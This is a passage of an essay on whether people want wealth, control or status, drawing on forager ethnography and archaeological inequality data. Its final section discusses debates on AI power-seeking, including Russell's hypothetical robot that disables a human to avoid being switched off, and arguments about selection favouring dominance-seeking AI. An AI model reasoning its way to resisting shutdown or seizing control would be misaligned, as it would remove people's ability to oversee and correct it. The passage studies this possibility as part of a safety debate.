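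Evidence about bequests is better because it doesn't depend on what people say. The economist Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired Americans with children ran down their wealth no more slowly than those without. Most of these retirees were not rich, but Wojciech Kopczuk (2007) studied the tax returns of large American estates. People who died after an illness of months or years left estates 15 to 20% smaller than those of otherwise similar people who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost income could not explain the difference. Kopczuk concluded that the sick had arranged their affairs to reduce the tax, so they evidently cared who got the money. But they waited until they knew they were dying, although they could have saved more tax by starting years earlier. Kopczuk took this as a sign that people want to hold on to wealth while alive more than they want to pass it on. Some may instead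 have delayed because they disliked thinking about death.

Control is easiest to study where voting power can be separated from wealth. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He could sell many of them and still run the company. Tesla has only one class of share, so Elon Musk can't increase his votes without also increasing his wealth. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He said he would accept a second class of shares with extra votes, but had heard that Delaware law did not let a publicly traded company create one.

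In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed a share award that could bring Musk to about that level. It would be worth close to $1 trillion if Tesla's market value reached $8.5 trillion and the company met a series of operating targets. Musk told investors in October that "it's not like I'm going to go spend the money", and that he wanted a strong influence over the robots Tesla planned to build. Shareholders approved the award in November, with more than 75% of votes in favour.

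Musk had an obvious interest in describing a trillion dollars as something other than pay. His earlier willingness to take votes without money is better evidence of what he wanted, because he would have given up the money if Tesla had been able to agree. It suggests that control was at least a large part of what he wanted, as it was for the people in Zurich who accepted worse gambles to make a decision themselves. He may have wanted control only as a means to build robots or to make sure nobody could dismiss him.

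Warren Buffett's case separates the two kinds of satiation. In his Giving Pledge letter, he wrote that if he spent more than 1% of his fortune on his family, "neither our happiness nor our well-being would be enhanced". The remaining 99% is the figure in the last row of the table above. He went on running Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, until he was 95. In November 2025, while speeding up his gifts to his children's foundations, he said he would keep a significant number of his high-vote shares until shareholders were as comfortable with his successor as they had been with him.

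A desire for control can't explain why people keep shares in companies they have left. Steve Ballmer stepped down as Microsoft's chief executive and left its board in 2014. He kept a stake of about 4%, too small to direct the company, and it has since made him more than $100 billion richer. He may enjoy owning the shares or feel loyal to the firm where he spent 34 years, but he would have become just as rich if he had forgotten he owned them.

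## How egalitarian foragers hold rank-seeking in check

The very rich can keep accumulating wealth because the law protects their property and most people around them accept this. In some hunter-gatherer societies, neighbours would demand the surplus the same day and laugh at anyone who gave them orders. If selection gave humans a desire for rank, it is puzzling that visitors to these societies see so little rank-seeking.

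### What is equal and what is not

Much of the classic evidence comes from three African peoples. The !Kung, whom most anthropologists now call the Ju/'hoansi, are one of the San peoples of the Kalahari. The Mbuti live in the Ituri rainforest in mobile groups of 20 to 100. The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. According to *Status does not predict stress*, about 250 of the roughly 1,000 Hadza still live mainly on wild food, in camps that average 30 adults and move every six weeks or so.

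In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn described egalitarian foragers as having immediate-return economies. They eat food soon after they get it and own little more than they can carry. Anyone can make tools, use the land, or leave for another camp. In delayed-return societies, people put work into things that yield a return later, such as stored food or beehives, and acquire rights over them. Owners can then withhold these things, and other people come to depend on the owners.

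Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, analysed 666 paragraphs from ethnographies to compare the Mbuti, San and Hadza with the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania, whose economy is closer to delayed-return. Moving between camps came up in 24% of the relevant paragraphs on the Mbuti, 30% on the San and 48% on the Hadza, but in under 5% of those on the Okiek, whose family lines own rights to honey and pass on hives. These figures measure how often ethnographers wrote about moving, mostly between 1950 and 1985, so they are only a rough guide to how often people moved.

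People with little food ask for a share, often loudly, instead of waiting for gifts. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) give the example of a Hadza who owns two knives and soon faces demands for one of them, and they compare the system to a tax of nearly 100%. People share large game more widely than any other food, although the anthropologist Richard Lee, in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society*, notes that !Kung women provide more of the food than men do. Among the !Kung, the right to divide the meat may belong to whoever lent the hunter his arrow, so the best archer does not always get the credit for sharing it.

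In the 1960s, Lee bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast with the !Kung, and for days people told him that it was a bag of bones and that everyone would go hungry. When the ox turned out to be covered in fat, his friends laughed and explained that they treated every successful hunter this way. A good hunter comes home quietly and says he has found nothing much, and the men who go to fetch the meat grumble about walking so far for so little. One man told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, so they call his meat worthless to cool his heart. Thomson and colleagues report that a successful !Kung hunter may also stop hunting for a while to let others get the attention.

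The !Kung have leaders, but they can only advise. People listen to good hunters and good speakers in the areas they know about, but may not listen to someone who is arrogant. The !Kung word for "chief" is a term of mockery.

Even so, these societies are unequal in several ways. Only initiated Hadza men may divide the most sacred and nutritious cuts of meat. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* cites evidence that men with better hunting reputations had younger wives. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find inequalities in seven areas, including leadership, gender and reproduction. Meliou and Ramoglou, in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, point out that childcare, or a lack of relatives elsewhere, can make it hard for some people to move away from a bully.

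### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why people in small societies live roughly as political equals, when African great apes, chiefdoms and states all have marked hierarchies. Earlier anthropologists had mostly pointed to automatic causes, such as the difficulty of getting rich when you have to carry everything you own. Boehm replied that many egalitarian peoples are settled farmers or herders. He thought these societies still had a hierarchy, but an upside-down one, in which followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces long extracts from his article.

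The process usually starts when someone oversteps in a small way. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm retells a case that the anthropologist Jean Briggs observed among the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen people in the Canadian Arctic. Inuttiaq, who led the band's Christian services, was more assertive than most Utku, and he began telling the congregation when to stand. People obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him until he stopped giving the order. Boehm considers much egalitarian control pre-emptive, as it was here, where standing harmed nobody but people worried about where Inuttiaq's boldness might lead.

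If ignoring someone is not enough, people criticize them openly. Any Mbuti may stand in the middle of the camp and harangue everyone, and naming the offender is especially mortifying. Among the Ju/'hoansi, older women are often the first to criticize someone in public, which may make a violent reply less likely. Thomson and colleagues note that stopping a real "big shot" generally takes several people acting together. They may exaggerate their mockery until the offender laughs too, which reduces resentment.

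Ostracism comes next. The Utku ostracized Briggs for three months, although for anger rather than ambition. She had once thrown a knife into a pile of fish in front of guests after slush fell into her typewriter. The Utku feared open anger in anyone because they thought an angry person might kill. Among the San, an offender who ignores criticism may feel so unwelcome that he leaves. Outright exile is rare, and the threat of it is often enough.

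The last resort is killing. Boehm's article cites the Yaruro of South America, who killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders, and the Iliaura of Australia, who handed a quarrelsome man to another people's vengeance party. Among the Hadza, one person can kill another by stealth, since the men own bows and poisoned arrows and everyone sleeps in the open. Lee described how a !Kung community killed /Twi, a man who had already killed other people. After the men shot him with many arrows, the women joined them in stabbing his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

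Sharing responsibility can make it worthwhile to stop a bully when acting alone would not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bully reduces the fitness of each of the other 20 adults in a camp by 3 units, and that the danger and trouble of stopping him take away 12 units in total. Anyone who stops him alone ends up 9 units worse off. If five people act together and share the burden equally, each loses 2.4 units and ends up 0.6 better off. But someone who stays out of it gains the full 3, so people need a further reason to join in. Thomson and colleagues mention the possibility that people who help to punish others are less likely to become targets later.

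Boehm supported his account by searching ethnographies of 48 small societies for reports that people had deliberately restrained a leader or would-be leader by criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal or killing. He set aside cases in which the intention was unclear. The Gebusi of New Guinea, for example, kill people they believe to be sorcerers, but Bruce Knauft, who studied them, did not think they were consciously picking out aggressive people. The survey is good evidence that followers in many parts of the world restrain leaders on purpose, but weak evidence of how often they do so, because an ethnographer who stays for a year or two will probably never see a killing.

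### A suppressed drive or a weak one

Boehm believes that foragers want to dominate as much as anyone else, but settle for equality because each of them wants even more to avoid being dominated. SIUE's *BOEHM*, a set of university notes, summarizes his view in the maxim "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated". On this view, people put so much effort into levelling because the drive to dominate is always there. Alternatively, most people may have only a weak drive to dominate, or one that becomes strong in certain circumstances, such as when there is stored food to control.

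| | Strong drive, held down by the group | Weak drive, or one that depends on circumstances | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to dominate | Many people try when they think they can succeed | A few unusual people try | Few serious upstarts, though sanctions may deter others |
| Effort spent on levelling | Constant | Needed mainly against the few | Frequent mockery, even of modest hunters |
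| Choices that neighbours can't see | Many people seek an advantage | Most people accept equality | Many Hadza take more than an equal share |
| When people settle down | Competition for rank grows wherever sanctions weaken | It grows where rank brings new benefits | More competition among settled !Kung and Lanoh |

The effort that goes into levelling is weaker evidence for Boehm's view than it seems, because a few domineering people could be enough to make it necessary. If only one adult in twenty were inclined to dominate others, a camp of 30 adults would still have a 79% chance of containing at least one such person (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). Camp membership also changes all the time, so people would need to stay alert even if most of them had no wish to rule. But the !Kung mock even good hunters who have shown no sign of arrogance, which suggests that they think success could make anyone arrogant.

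One of Briggs's observations favours Boehm. The Utku admired Inuttiaq despite his un-Utku manner, and she wondered whether they enjoyed watching him play a part they would have liked to play themselves. Her guess about their feelings was well informed, since she lived in his household for two winters.

A better test is what people do when their neighbours can't see them. *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) uses a game played in 2019 with 117 Hadza adults in 11 camps to test whether foragers share because they want fairness for its own sake. Each player started with more or fewer tokens than an anonymous campmate and could give or take tokens. A token was worth one banana chip at the end. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, 41% of players who started with more gave some away and 30% took even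 more. Among those who started with less, 59% took tokens, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common choice in both situations was to take everything.

The players did not have a strong inner preference for equality. But a hungry person can take a campmate's banana chips without wanting to rule him, so the game is better evidence that players wanted food than that they wanted to dominate. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that in an earlier experiment with honey, the Hadza's contributions to a common pot followed the norms of their current camp, rather than a fixed tendency in each person to be generous or stingy.

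Changes in how foragers live also fit both readings. Some !Kung who settled in one place began to store food and compete for territory, and developed centralized leadership and differences in wealth. When the Lanoh of Malaysia moved into larger communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased and elders asserted more control over younger people. Boehm could say that people were now acting on a drive that had been suppressed, because unhappy followers could no longer simply leave. Someone who thinks the drive depends on circumstances could reply that leadership had become worth having. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage, have kept their consensus-based politics despite being fairly settled, but they still penalize people who put themselves above others.

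The sanctions themselves are evidence that people want esteem. Mockery would have little effect on someone who didn't care what others thought of him. Ethnographers describe the !Kung as extremely dependent on companionship and belonging, and a hunter keeps everyone's good opinion by belittling his own kill. Someone with Byrnes's "approval reward" would learn to be modest in a !Kung camp and to advertise his successes in a sales office. Respect may also matter for practical reasons, since an unpopular Mbuti can lose his share of the meat. Still, the ethnography fits a widespread desire for esteem better than a universal desire to give orders.

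Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden call a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy, even if they don't particularly value equality. People in such a society may resist a bully mainly because they don't want anyone interfering with them, a motive that also appears in economists' experiments on control. This explanation has an advantage over Boehm's maxim because it doesn't assume that each person would dominate the others if he could.

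### Tolerated taking and the distant past

Much of the sharing may have little to do with rank. Suppose a hunter kills a large antelope and his family can eat only a tenth of it before it rots. The rest is of almost no use to them but very useful to hungry neighbours, who will argue harder to get it than he will to keep it. Some anthropologists call this "tolerated theft". Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) quotes Stibbard-Hawkes on how directly people make such demands, arguing and even insulting anyone who has too much. The portions can end up equal even if nobody is trying to keep the hunter humble. But tolerated theft doesn't explain why people insult the meat, since nobody gets a bigger portion by calling it worthless.

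A broader criticism is that recent nomads may be poor models of people in the Pleistocene. In 2022 Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that farming peoples have often pushed today's foragers onto marginal land, and that anthropologists have underestimated how many foragers lived in settled, stratified societies long before agriculture. Thomson and colleagues ran into this problem when they first searched hunter-gatherer ethnographies worldwide. The first 400 paragraphs they coded contained little about egalitarianism and more about hierarchy, though searching under headings such as "social stratification" may have biased the result. They then concentrated on Africa, where the best-known egalitarian groups live.

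If nearly all of our ancestors lived in bands that humbled or killed domineering men, selection would have worked against open bullying for thousands of generations. It could have weakened the drive to dominate, or made people better at hiding it and at winning respect by being generous. If many ancestors instead lived in ranked villages, or moved between the two ways of life, selection may have favoured a conditional drive, much like the rule by which cleaner fish change sex. People would then be ambitious only where ambition was more likely to help them than to put them in danger. It is hard to decide between these histories because archaeologists can sometimes find evidence of unequal wealth, but mockery leaves no trace.

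### Attachment to possessions

Apicella and colleagues found a difference among the Hadza in the endowment effect, the tendency, seen in many experiments, to value a thing more once you own it. In a classic study, people who had received a mug or a chocolate bar kept it about 90% of the time when offered the other, although people given a free choice split about evenly.

Apicella and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 91 Hadza adults from eight camps. Each person received one of two kinds of biscuit at random and could swap it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Because the assignment was random, about half the people should have swapped if ownership made no difference. In isolated camps, people swapped 53% of the time. In camps near the village of Mangola, where tourists often visited and the Hadza sold them bows and arrows, people swapped only 25% of the time.

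It's unlikely that so large a gap arose because people who were more attached to their belongings moved closer to the village. Only 3.8% of the social ties in the relevant camps crossed between the western side of the lake and the Mangola side, so probably few people had migrated. Within each region, living nearer to the village made no clear difference. Apicella and colleagues say they can't tell which part of outside contact mattered, because people near Mangola had met markets, new goods and Westerners all at once.

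They also consider whether attachment to possessions might be an ancient trait that forager culture suppresses, since some experiments have found the endowment effect in monkeys. This is Boehm's argument applied to property. But neighbours who would demand a second lighter have no reason to care which of two lighters a person keeps, so fear of their demands can't explain why isolated Hadza swapped so freely. If culture were suppressing the trait, their upbringing would have had to weaken the attachment itself. It is simpler to suppose that life near Mangola strengthened the attachment among the Hadza there, much as experience can make money attractive to a miser.

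In the token game many Hadza took everything they could get, so they wanted more food even if they felt no special attachment to things they already had, such as a lighter. In the same game, Hadza who knew more about market societies accepted inequality more readily, and took less from others when they themselves had more. Kristopher Smith, the lead researcher, told Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous* (2026) that outside contact was leading to more inequality, because people who had less were no longer willing to take. According to Baylor University, Stibbard-Hawkes has found that the Hadza expect people to share wild foods such as meat, but have very different ideas about sharing cash or grain.

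## Why large differences in wealth came late

To build up a fortune, people need something that lasts, that others can't easily take, and that their children can inherit. For most of human history, few people had anything like this. Meat spoils within days, while grain and cash keep, which may be one reason the Hadza have different ideas about sharing meat than about sharing grain or cash. According to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, signs of lasting, institutionalized inequality are rare in the archaeological record before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,000 years ago, though some researchers dispute this. If people inherit a drive to acquire property, it had little visible effect for a very long time.

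### The Gini coefficient

Researchers usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in wealth between two households divided by twice the average household's wealth. The example below uses two villages of five houses. Each village has 300 square metres of floor in total, so the average house has 60.

| Village | Floor areas in square metres | Average difference between two houses | Gini coefficient |
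|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 20 | 20/120 = 0.17 |
| B | 30, 40, 50, 60, 120 | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 |

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would be 0 for five equal houses and 1 for a village where one household owned everything. Nature Middle East (2017) puts the coefficient for wealth in the United States at 0.8.

### What children inherit

Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, estimated how strongly wealth passes from parents to children in 21 societies. They counted three kinds of wealth. Embodied wealth includes strength, body weight and skills, relational wealth consists of allies and food-sharing partners, and material wealth includes land, livestock and household goods. In their model, which uses the logarithm of wealth,

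child's wealth = β × parents' wealth + (1 − β) × average wealth + chance.

Chance covers events such as illness, theft and a lucky harvest. If β is 0, children can expect to be average whatever their parents had. Among foragers β is 0.19 overall, so if parents have twice the typical wealth, their children can expect about 14% more than typical, and their grandchildren about 3% more. For livestock β averages 0.66, and the corresponding figures are 58% and 35%.

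| How people live | Share of well-being that depends on material wealth | β, all wealth | Gini coefficient | How much likelier a child of the richest tenth is to end up there than a child of the poorest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 15% | 0.19 | 0.25 | Over 3 times |
| Gardeners | 21% | 0.18 | 0.27 | Over 3 times |
| Farmers | 59% | 0.36 | 0.48 | About 11 times |
| Herders | 61% | 0.43 | 0.42 | Over 20 times |

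Foragers live mainly by strength, skill and friendships, which parents can't simply hand over to their children as herders can their animals. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* adds that livestock holds its value for years and multiplies, and that owners of large herds can often increase them faster than owners of small ones.

The gardeners grow crops, usually without ploughs, on land that is not scarce. They are about as equal as the foragers, so growing food doesn't by itself produce rich families. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that ownership of land and livestock matters more. They attribute 45% of the difference in inheritance between the two more equal groups and the two less equal ones to the greater importance of material wealth among herders and farmers. They attribute the other 55% to institutions, mainly because children's material wealth depends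 more on their parents' wealth in those societies.

Inheritance can't explain the whole gap in inequality, however. In the model, the variance of log wealth eventually settles at

σ²/(1 − β²),

where σ² is the variance of the chance gains and losses. Even the β for livestock multiplies this variance by less than 1.8. If wealth follows a lognormal distribution, a common assumption, going from the foragers' Gini coefficient to the herders' takes about three times the variance. Herders therefore probably have larger swings in fortune too, which Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues could not measure. Some of their estimates also rest on few families. The one for !Kung exchange partners, for example, comes from 26 pairs of parents and children.

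### Ten thousand years of houses

Archaeologists can estimate a prehistoric family's wealth from the size of its house, since they can rarely count its cattle. *Kuznets at -7000* (Kohler, Green and Ortman 2026) argues that households with more children, more stored goods or more ceremonial duties need more space, so house size reflects all three kinds of wealth to some extent. In 2017 a team led by the anthropologist Timothy Kohler compared houses at 63 sites in Europe, Asia, and North and Central America. According to *The wealth of Neolithic nations* in Cosmos, inequality generally increased as people domesticated plants and animals and as their communities grew, and it later rose further in Eurasia than in the Americas. Kohler's team thought draught animals originally caused this difference, because a farmer with oxen can work far more land.

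Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, using about 47,000 houses from more than 1,100 sites. They dated each site by the time since farming became common in its region.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
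| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| Over 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

In small settlements outside any larger network, the figure stayed near 0.25 for thousands of years after farming began. Inequality grew where some settlements ranked above others, and it grew most in the highest-ranked ones. Kohler and colleagues suggest that families who moved to larger settlements left behind the neighbours whose sharing and mockery had kept people roughly equal.

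Scarce land was the other consistent cause. Where land is plentiful, a family's harvest depends on how many workers it has, which parents can't leave to their children. Where land is scarce, its owners have an advantage that they can pass on to their heirs. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, found an average Gini coefficient of 0.239 at 734 sites where labour limited production, and 0.394 at 442 sites where land or other material wealth did. The second group was more unequal in all seven regions they studied, although some regions had only one or two sites of one kind. They often identified scarce land by large terraces or irrigation works, which a powerful elite might have built for other reasons. But Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, used an annual estimate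 of how much farmland remained unoccupied, and also found more inequality when there was less of it.

The evidence on draught animals is mixed. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared inequality in the 2,000 years before and after crops, herding and animal traction each became common, and found no clear change after any of them. Inequality may have fallen slightly after herding and traction, perhaps because the number of ox teams determined the size of a farm and many farms had the same number. Bogaard and colleagues see an effect over a longer period. Inequality kept rising for millennia in the eastern hemisphere, where oxen pulled ploughs, but rose and then fell in the western hemisphere, where people built terraces and canals by hand.

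Metals don't explain the rise either. Sites with iron smelting were more equal on average, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that iron helped ordinary farmers produce more. Inequality did vary with political organization. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) found in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* that at sites with at least 50 measured houses, the number of levels in the political hierarchy accounted for 27% of the variation in inequality. A measure that also included how far rulers concentrated power accounted for 42%.

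House size is a rough measure of wealth. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* concludes that it underestimates inequality in wealth, and a chief's cattle or gold may take up no floor space. The sample also contains few mobile foragers and herders, whose dwellings leave little trace. The low inequality figure for people without farming therefore comes mostly from those who built lasting houses, and mobile bands may have been even more equal.

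### Unequal foragers and equal farmers

Some foragers became unequal without farming. On the Pacific Northwest Coast, people settled near rich fishing grounds. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues point out that families or larger groups could defend the best fishing sites and pass them on. Kohler and colleagues report Gini coefficients of up to 0.38 at 16 settlements there, dating from about 1000 BC to AD 910. The highest is close to the average for farming sites where land was scarce. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* mentions archaeological signs of slavery on this coast. Fortified settlements in western Siberia were even more unequal in the late seventh millennium BC.

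The Carpathian Basin in central Europe is the opposite case. Farmers arrived there around 6000 BC. Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, found that house sizes over the next five millennia had an average Gini coefficient of 0.21, with no significant difference between early and late sites. An earlier study found a Gini of about 0.73 to 0.75 for grave goods. A rich funeral displayed a family's importance but reduced its wealth, because the living could not inherit what they buried. Duffy and colleagues also mention communities that split up and others that used their surplus labour to dig enormous ditches. Few houses survive from about 3800 to 2000 BC, however, which leaves a long gap in their evidence.

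Some much older graves are also rich. *A multi-analytical study of the Montelirio beaded attires* describes a man buried at Sunghir in Russia, in about 32,000 BC, under some 3,000 mammoth-ivory beads. At Mal'ta in Siberia, a child of three or four had a necklace of 120 beads and an ivory tiara. A child that young can't have earned them, which might suggest that he inherited a high rank. *The Siberian Paleolithic site of Mal'ta* mentions another view, that the objects relate to initiation into the afterlife and the passage to adulthood. A few graves scattered over thousands of years aren't enough to show whether any family stayed rich.

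In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow used cases like these to dispute the familiar story in which small, equal bands take up farming, grow and become unequal. They argued that people had tried many political arrangements long before farming, and that some moved between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. The 2025 comparisons partly support them. Feinman and colleagues found that inequality followed no uniform path across regions and was low in some large cities where people shared power, such as Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended, but seems to have risen in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined. But average inequality worldwide rose over the millennia, and Kohler and colleagues reject the idea that inequality in prehistory was isolated or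 rare. House sizes can't be used to test the claim about seasons, because a house stays the same size when its owner's rank changes for part of the year.

### A drive for property or for status

If people had an inherited craving for property, as they have for sweetness, we would expect them to indulge it as soon as they could, just as they quickly took to cheap sugar. But inequality in house size hardly changed for about 1,500 years, or some 75 generations, after farmers had grain to store and animals to own. Such a drive also had little chance to evolve among mobile foragers, who owned little, and the 500 or so generations since farming began are probably too few to produce a complex new motive.

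The late appearance of large differences in wealth is evidence against a specific drive for property, but it is not conclusive. The Gini coefficient measures the gaps between households, not how much each one wants, so it is zero if everyone in a village hoards equally. Kohler, Green and Ortman found signs that houses tended to get bigger before they became more unequal, so early farmers may have been acquiring more while remaining about as wealthy as their neighbours. Their harvests may also have left little to accumulate, or their neighbours may have made them share it.

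An old desire for status fits the record more easily, because people can satisfy it with whatever earns respect where they live. Kerig and colleagues compare early farmers with gardening peoples in New Guinea. Where people moved their gardens often and left land fallow for more than a decade, men won prestige mainly through war, hunting and ritual, and nobody grew rich. Where people gardened more intensively, "big men" gathered large numbers of pigs and shell valuables and won prestige by giving them away, whereas men with a strong drive for property would have kept them. The big men kept little of this wealth, and their houses were not much larger than other people's.

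Where people could store wealth, defend it and leave it to their children, keeping it could bring respect too, and some owners may then have come to value it for its own sake, as a miser does. But the same history would follow if people had no drive for status and simply saw that wealth and a good name were useful. Archaeologists would find the same modest house whether a big man gave away his pigs because he loved being admired or because he wanted his neighbours in his debt.

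## Whether human power drives are evidence that AI will seek power

The big men's motives also matter to the debate about AI, because people who disagree about its dangers often disagree about human ambition. Some regard ambition as a quirk of social primates, while others see it as a sign that power is useful for almost any goal.

### The sceptics' argument

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that people fear AI will seek power because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, who could use intelligence to win rank. In Zador and LeCun's view, intelligence helps its owner pursue goals but doesn't supply them, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

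The argument is that people seek power because natural selection gave them a drive for it, and since natural selection did not make AI systems, they will have no reason to seek power unless someone builds the drive into them. Most of the dispute is about whether lacking the drive means having no reason to seek power.

LeCun has kept to this position. In early 2024 he told the journalist Billy Perrigo that evolution had hardwired a drive for domination, or at least influence, into some humans because we are a social species with a hierarchy. He said orangutans lack this drive because they aren't social and have no use for it. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, he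 said humans want to dominate because we are social animals who crave prestige. But people can crave prestige without wanting to dominate anyone, as the !Kung hunters who belittle their own kills seem to do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker lists power and status among the many goals that natural selection built into people, alongside comfort, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones. He thinks that imagining an intelligent tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination" is a questionable extrapolation from humans. In a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress, Pinker gives women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming a ruthless conquistador.

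Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), blames part of the confusion on the word "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that they keep in every situation and will not trade away, along with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, whereas a program's goals are narrow targets for a particular task. Boudry's essay for Human Progress points out that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to checkmate its opponent.

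### Whether AI escapes selection

Some critics argue that AI systems are subject to natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet the minimal conditions for it. They differ from one another, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems that seek dominance, as it often has among animals.

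Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions and has produced docile animals. AI developers choose which systems to copy, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so the process is much less blind than evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems that escaped control and reproduced without supervision could become very dangerous.

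However, domestication produces whatever traits the breeder wants, and people have bred guard dogs as well as lapdogs. The writer Robert Wright argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* that customers will want AI agents that conceal the customers' weak negotiating positions and are good at "sensing and currying power". If so, the market could favour AI that is skilled at winning power, even if no designer meant to make it love power.

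Wright also doubts that AI is as foreign to human nature as the sceptics suppose. When he gave GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end, it answered "schadenfreude". Fortune (2026) reports his view that a neural network trained on human writing will "kind of reverse engineer the human mind". But a model can recognize a feeling without having it, just as a novelist can describe a tyrant without wanting to be one. Boudry accepts that models trained on human writing can act out human deceit, which is dangerous whether or not they want anything. Whether training could also give them lasting drives is a separate question.

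### Power without a drive

Other critics accept that AI has no evolved drives but say that it could seek power without them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued this in an online exchange that followed the 2019 article and was reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot any hatred, fear of death or desire for power.

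Suppose the chance that the human will interfere is 1%. If the robot leaves him alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time. If it presses the button, it always delivers the coffee. A robot that cares only about delivering the coffee will press the button for that one extra percentage point.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button brought a 5% chance that other people would stop the robot, its success rate would fall to 95%, and it would do better to leave the human alone. Russell's example still shows that the sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow from their premises, since this robot has a reason to seek control but no drive to do so. He had not claimed that every robot should press the button in every world.

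LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, that engineers would build safeguards into its objective as car makers install brakes, and that they could correct mistakes when they appeared. Russell replied that, by LeCun's own account of why Facebook stopped maximizing clicks, the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people could solve the problem of giving machines the right values. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not.

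By this point the sceptics had stopped arguing that a machine would have no reason to seek power, and argued instead that its makers could outweigh that reason. They may be right, but they need evidence about engineering, which the evolution of primates doesn't provide.

Boudry's distinction between two kinds of goal is more relevant here, because a system with no aims beyond its next move has little use for power. How long a system's aims last depends on its design, and Boudry recommends keeping them conditional and limited in time. One reader commented under *What Does AI Want?* that the length of time AI agents pursue goals is doubling about every seven months. An agent that works on a project for weeks has more time to benefit from a larger budget or fewer interruptions.

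### What the drive is evidence of

Some people go further and treat human ambition as evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals. They argue that natural selection favoured a desire for rank because rank was useful, so the desire is evidence of that usefulness. An intelligent planner should be able to discover the same usefulness by reasoning.

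In the sceptics' own animal examples, the drive for dominance seems to appear where dominance brings advantages. Zador and LeCun note that male Asian elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while the females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans mostly live alone and have few others to dominate.

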